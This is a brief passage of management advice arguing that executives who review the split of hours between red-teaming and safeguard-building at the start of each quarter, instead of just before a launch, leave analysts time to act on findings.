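Executives who review the division of hours just before a launch will nearly always favour red-teaming, because engineers can still fix an exploit but no longer have time to build a new kind of safeguard. If they review it at the start of each quarter instead, analysts can ask for more hours while there is still time to act on their findings.
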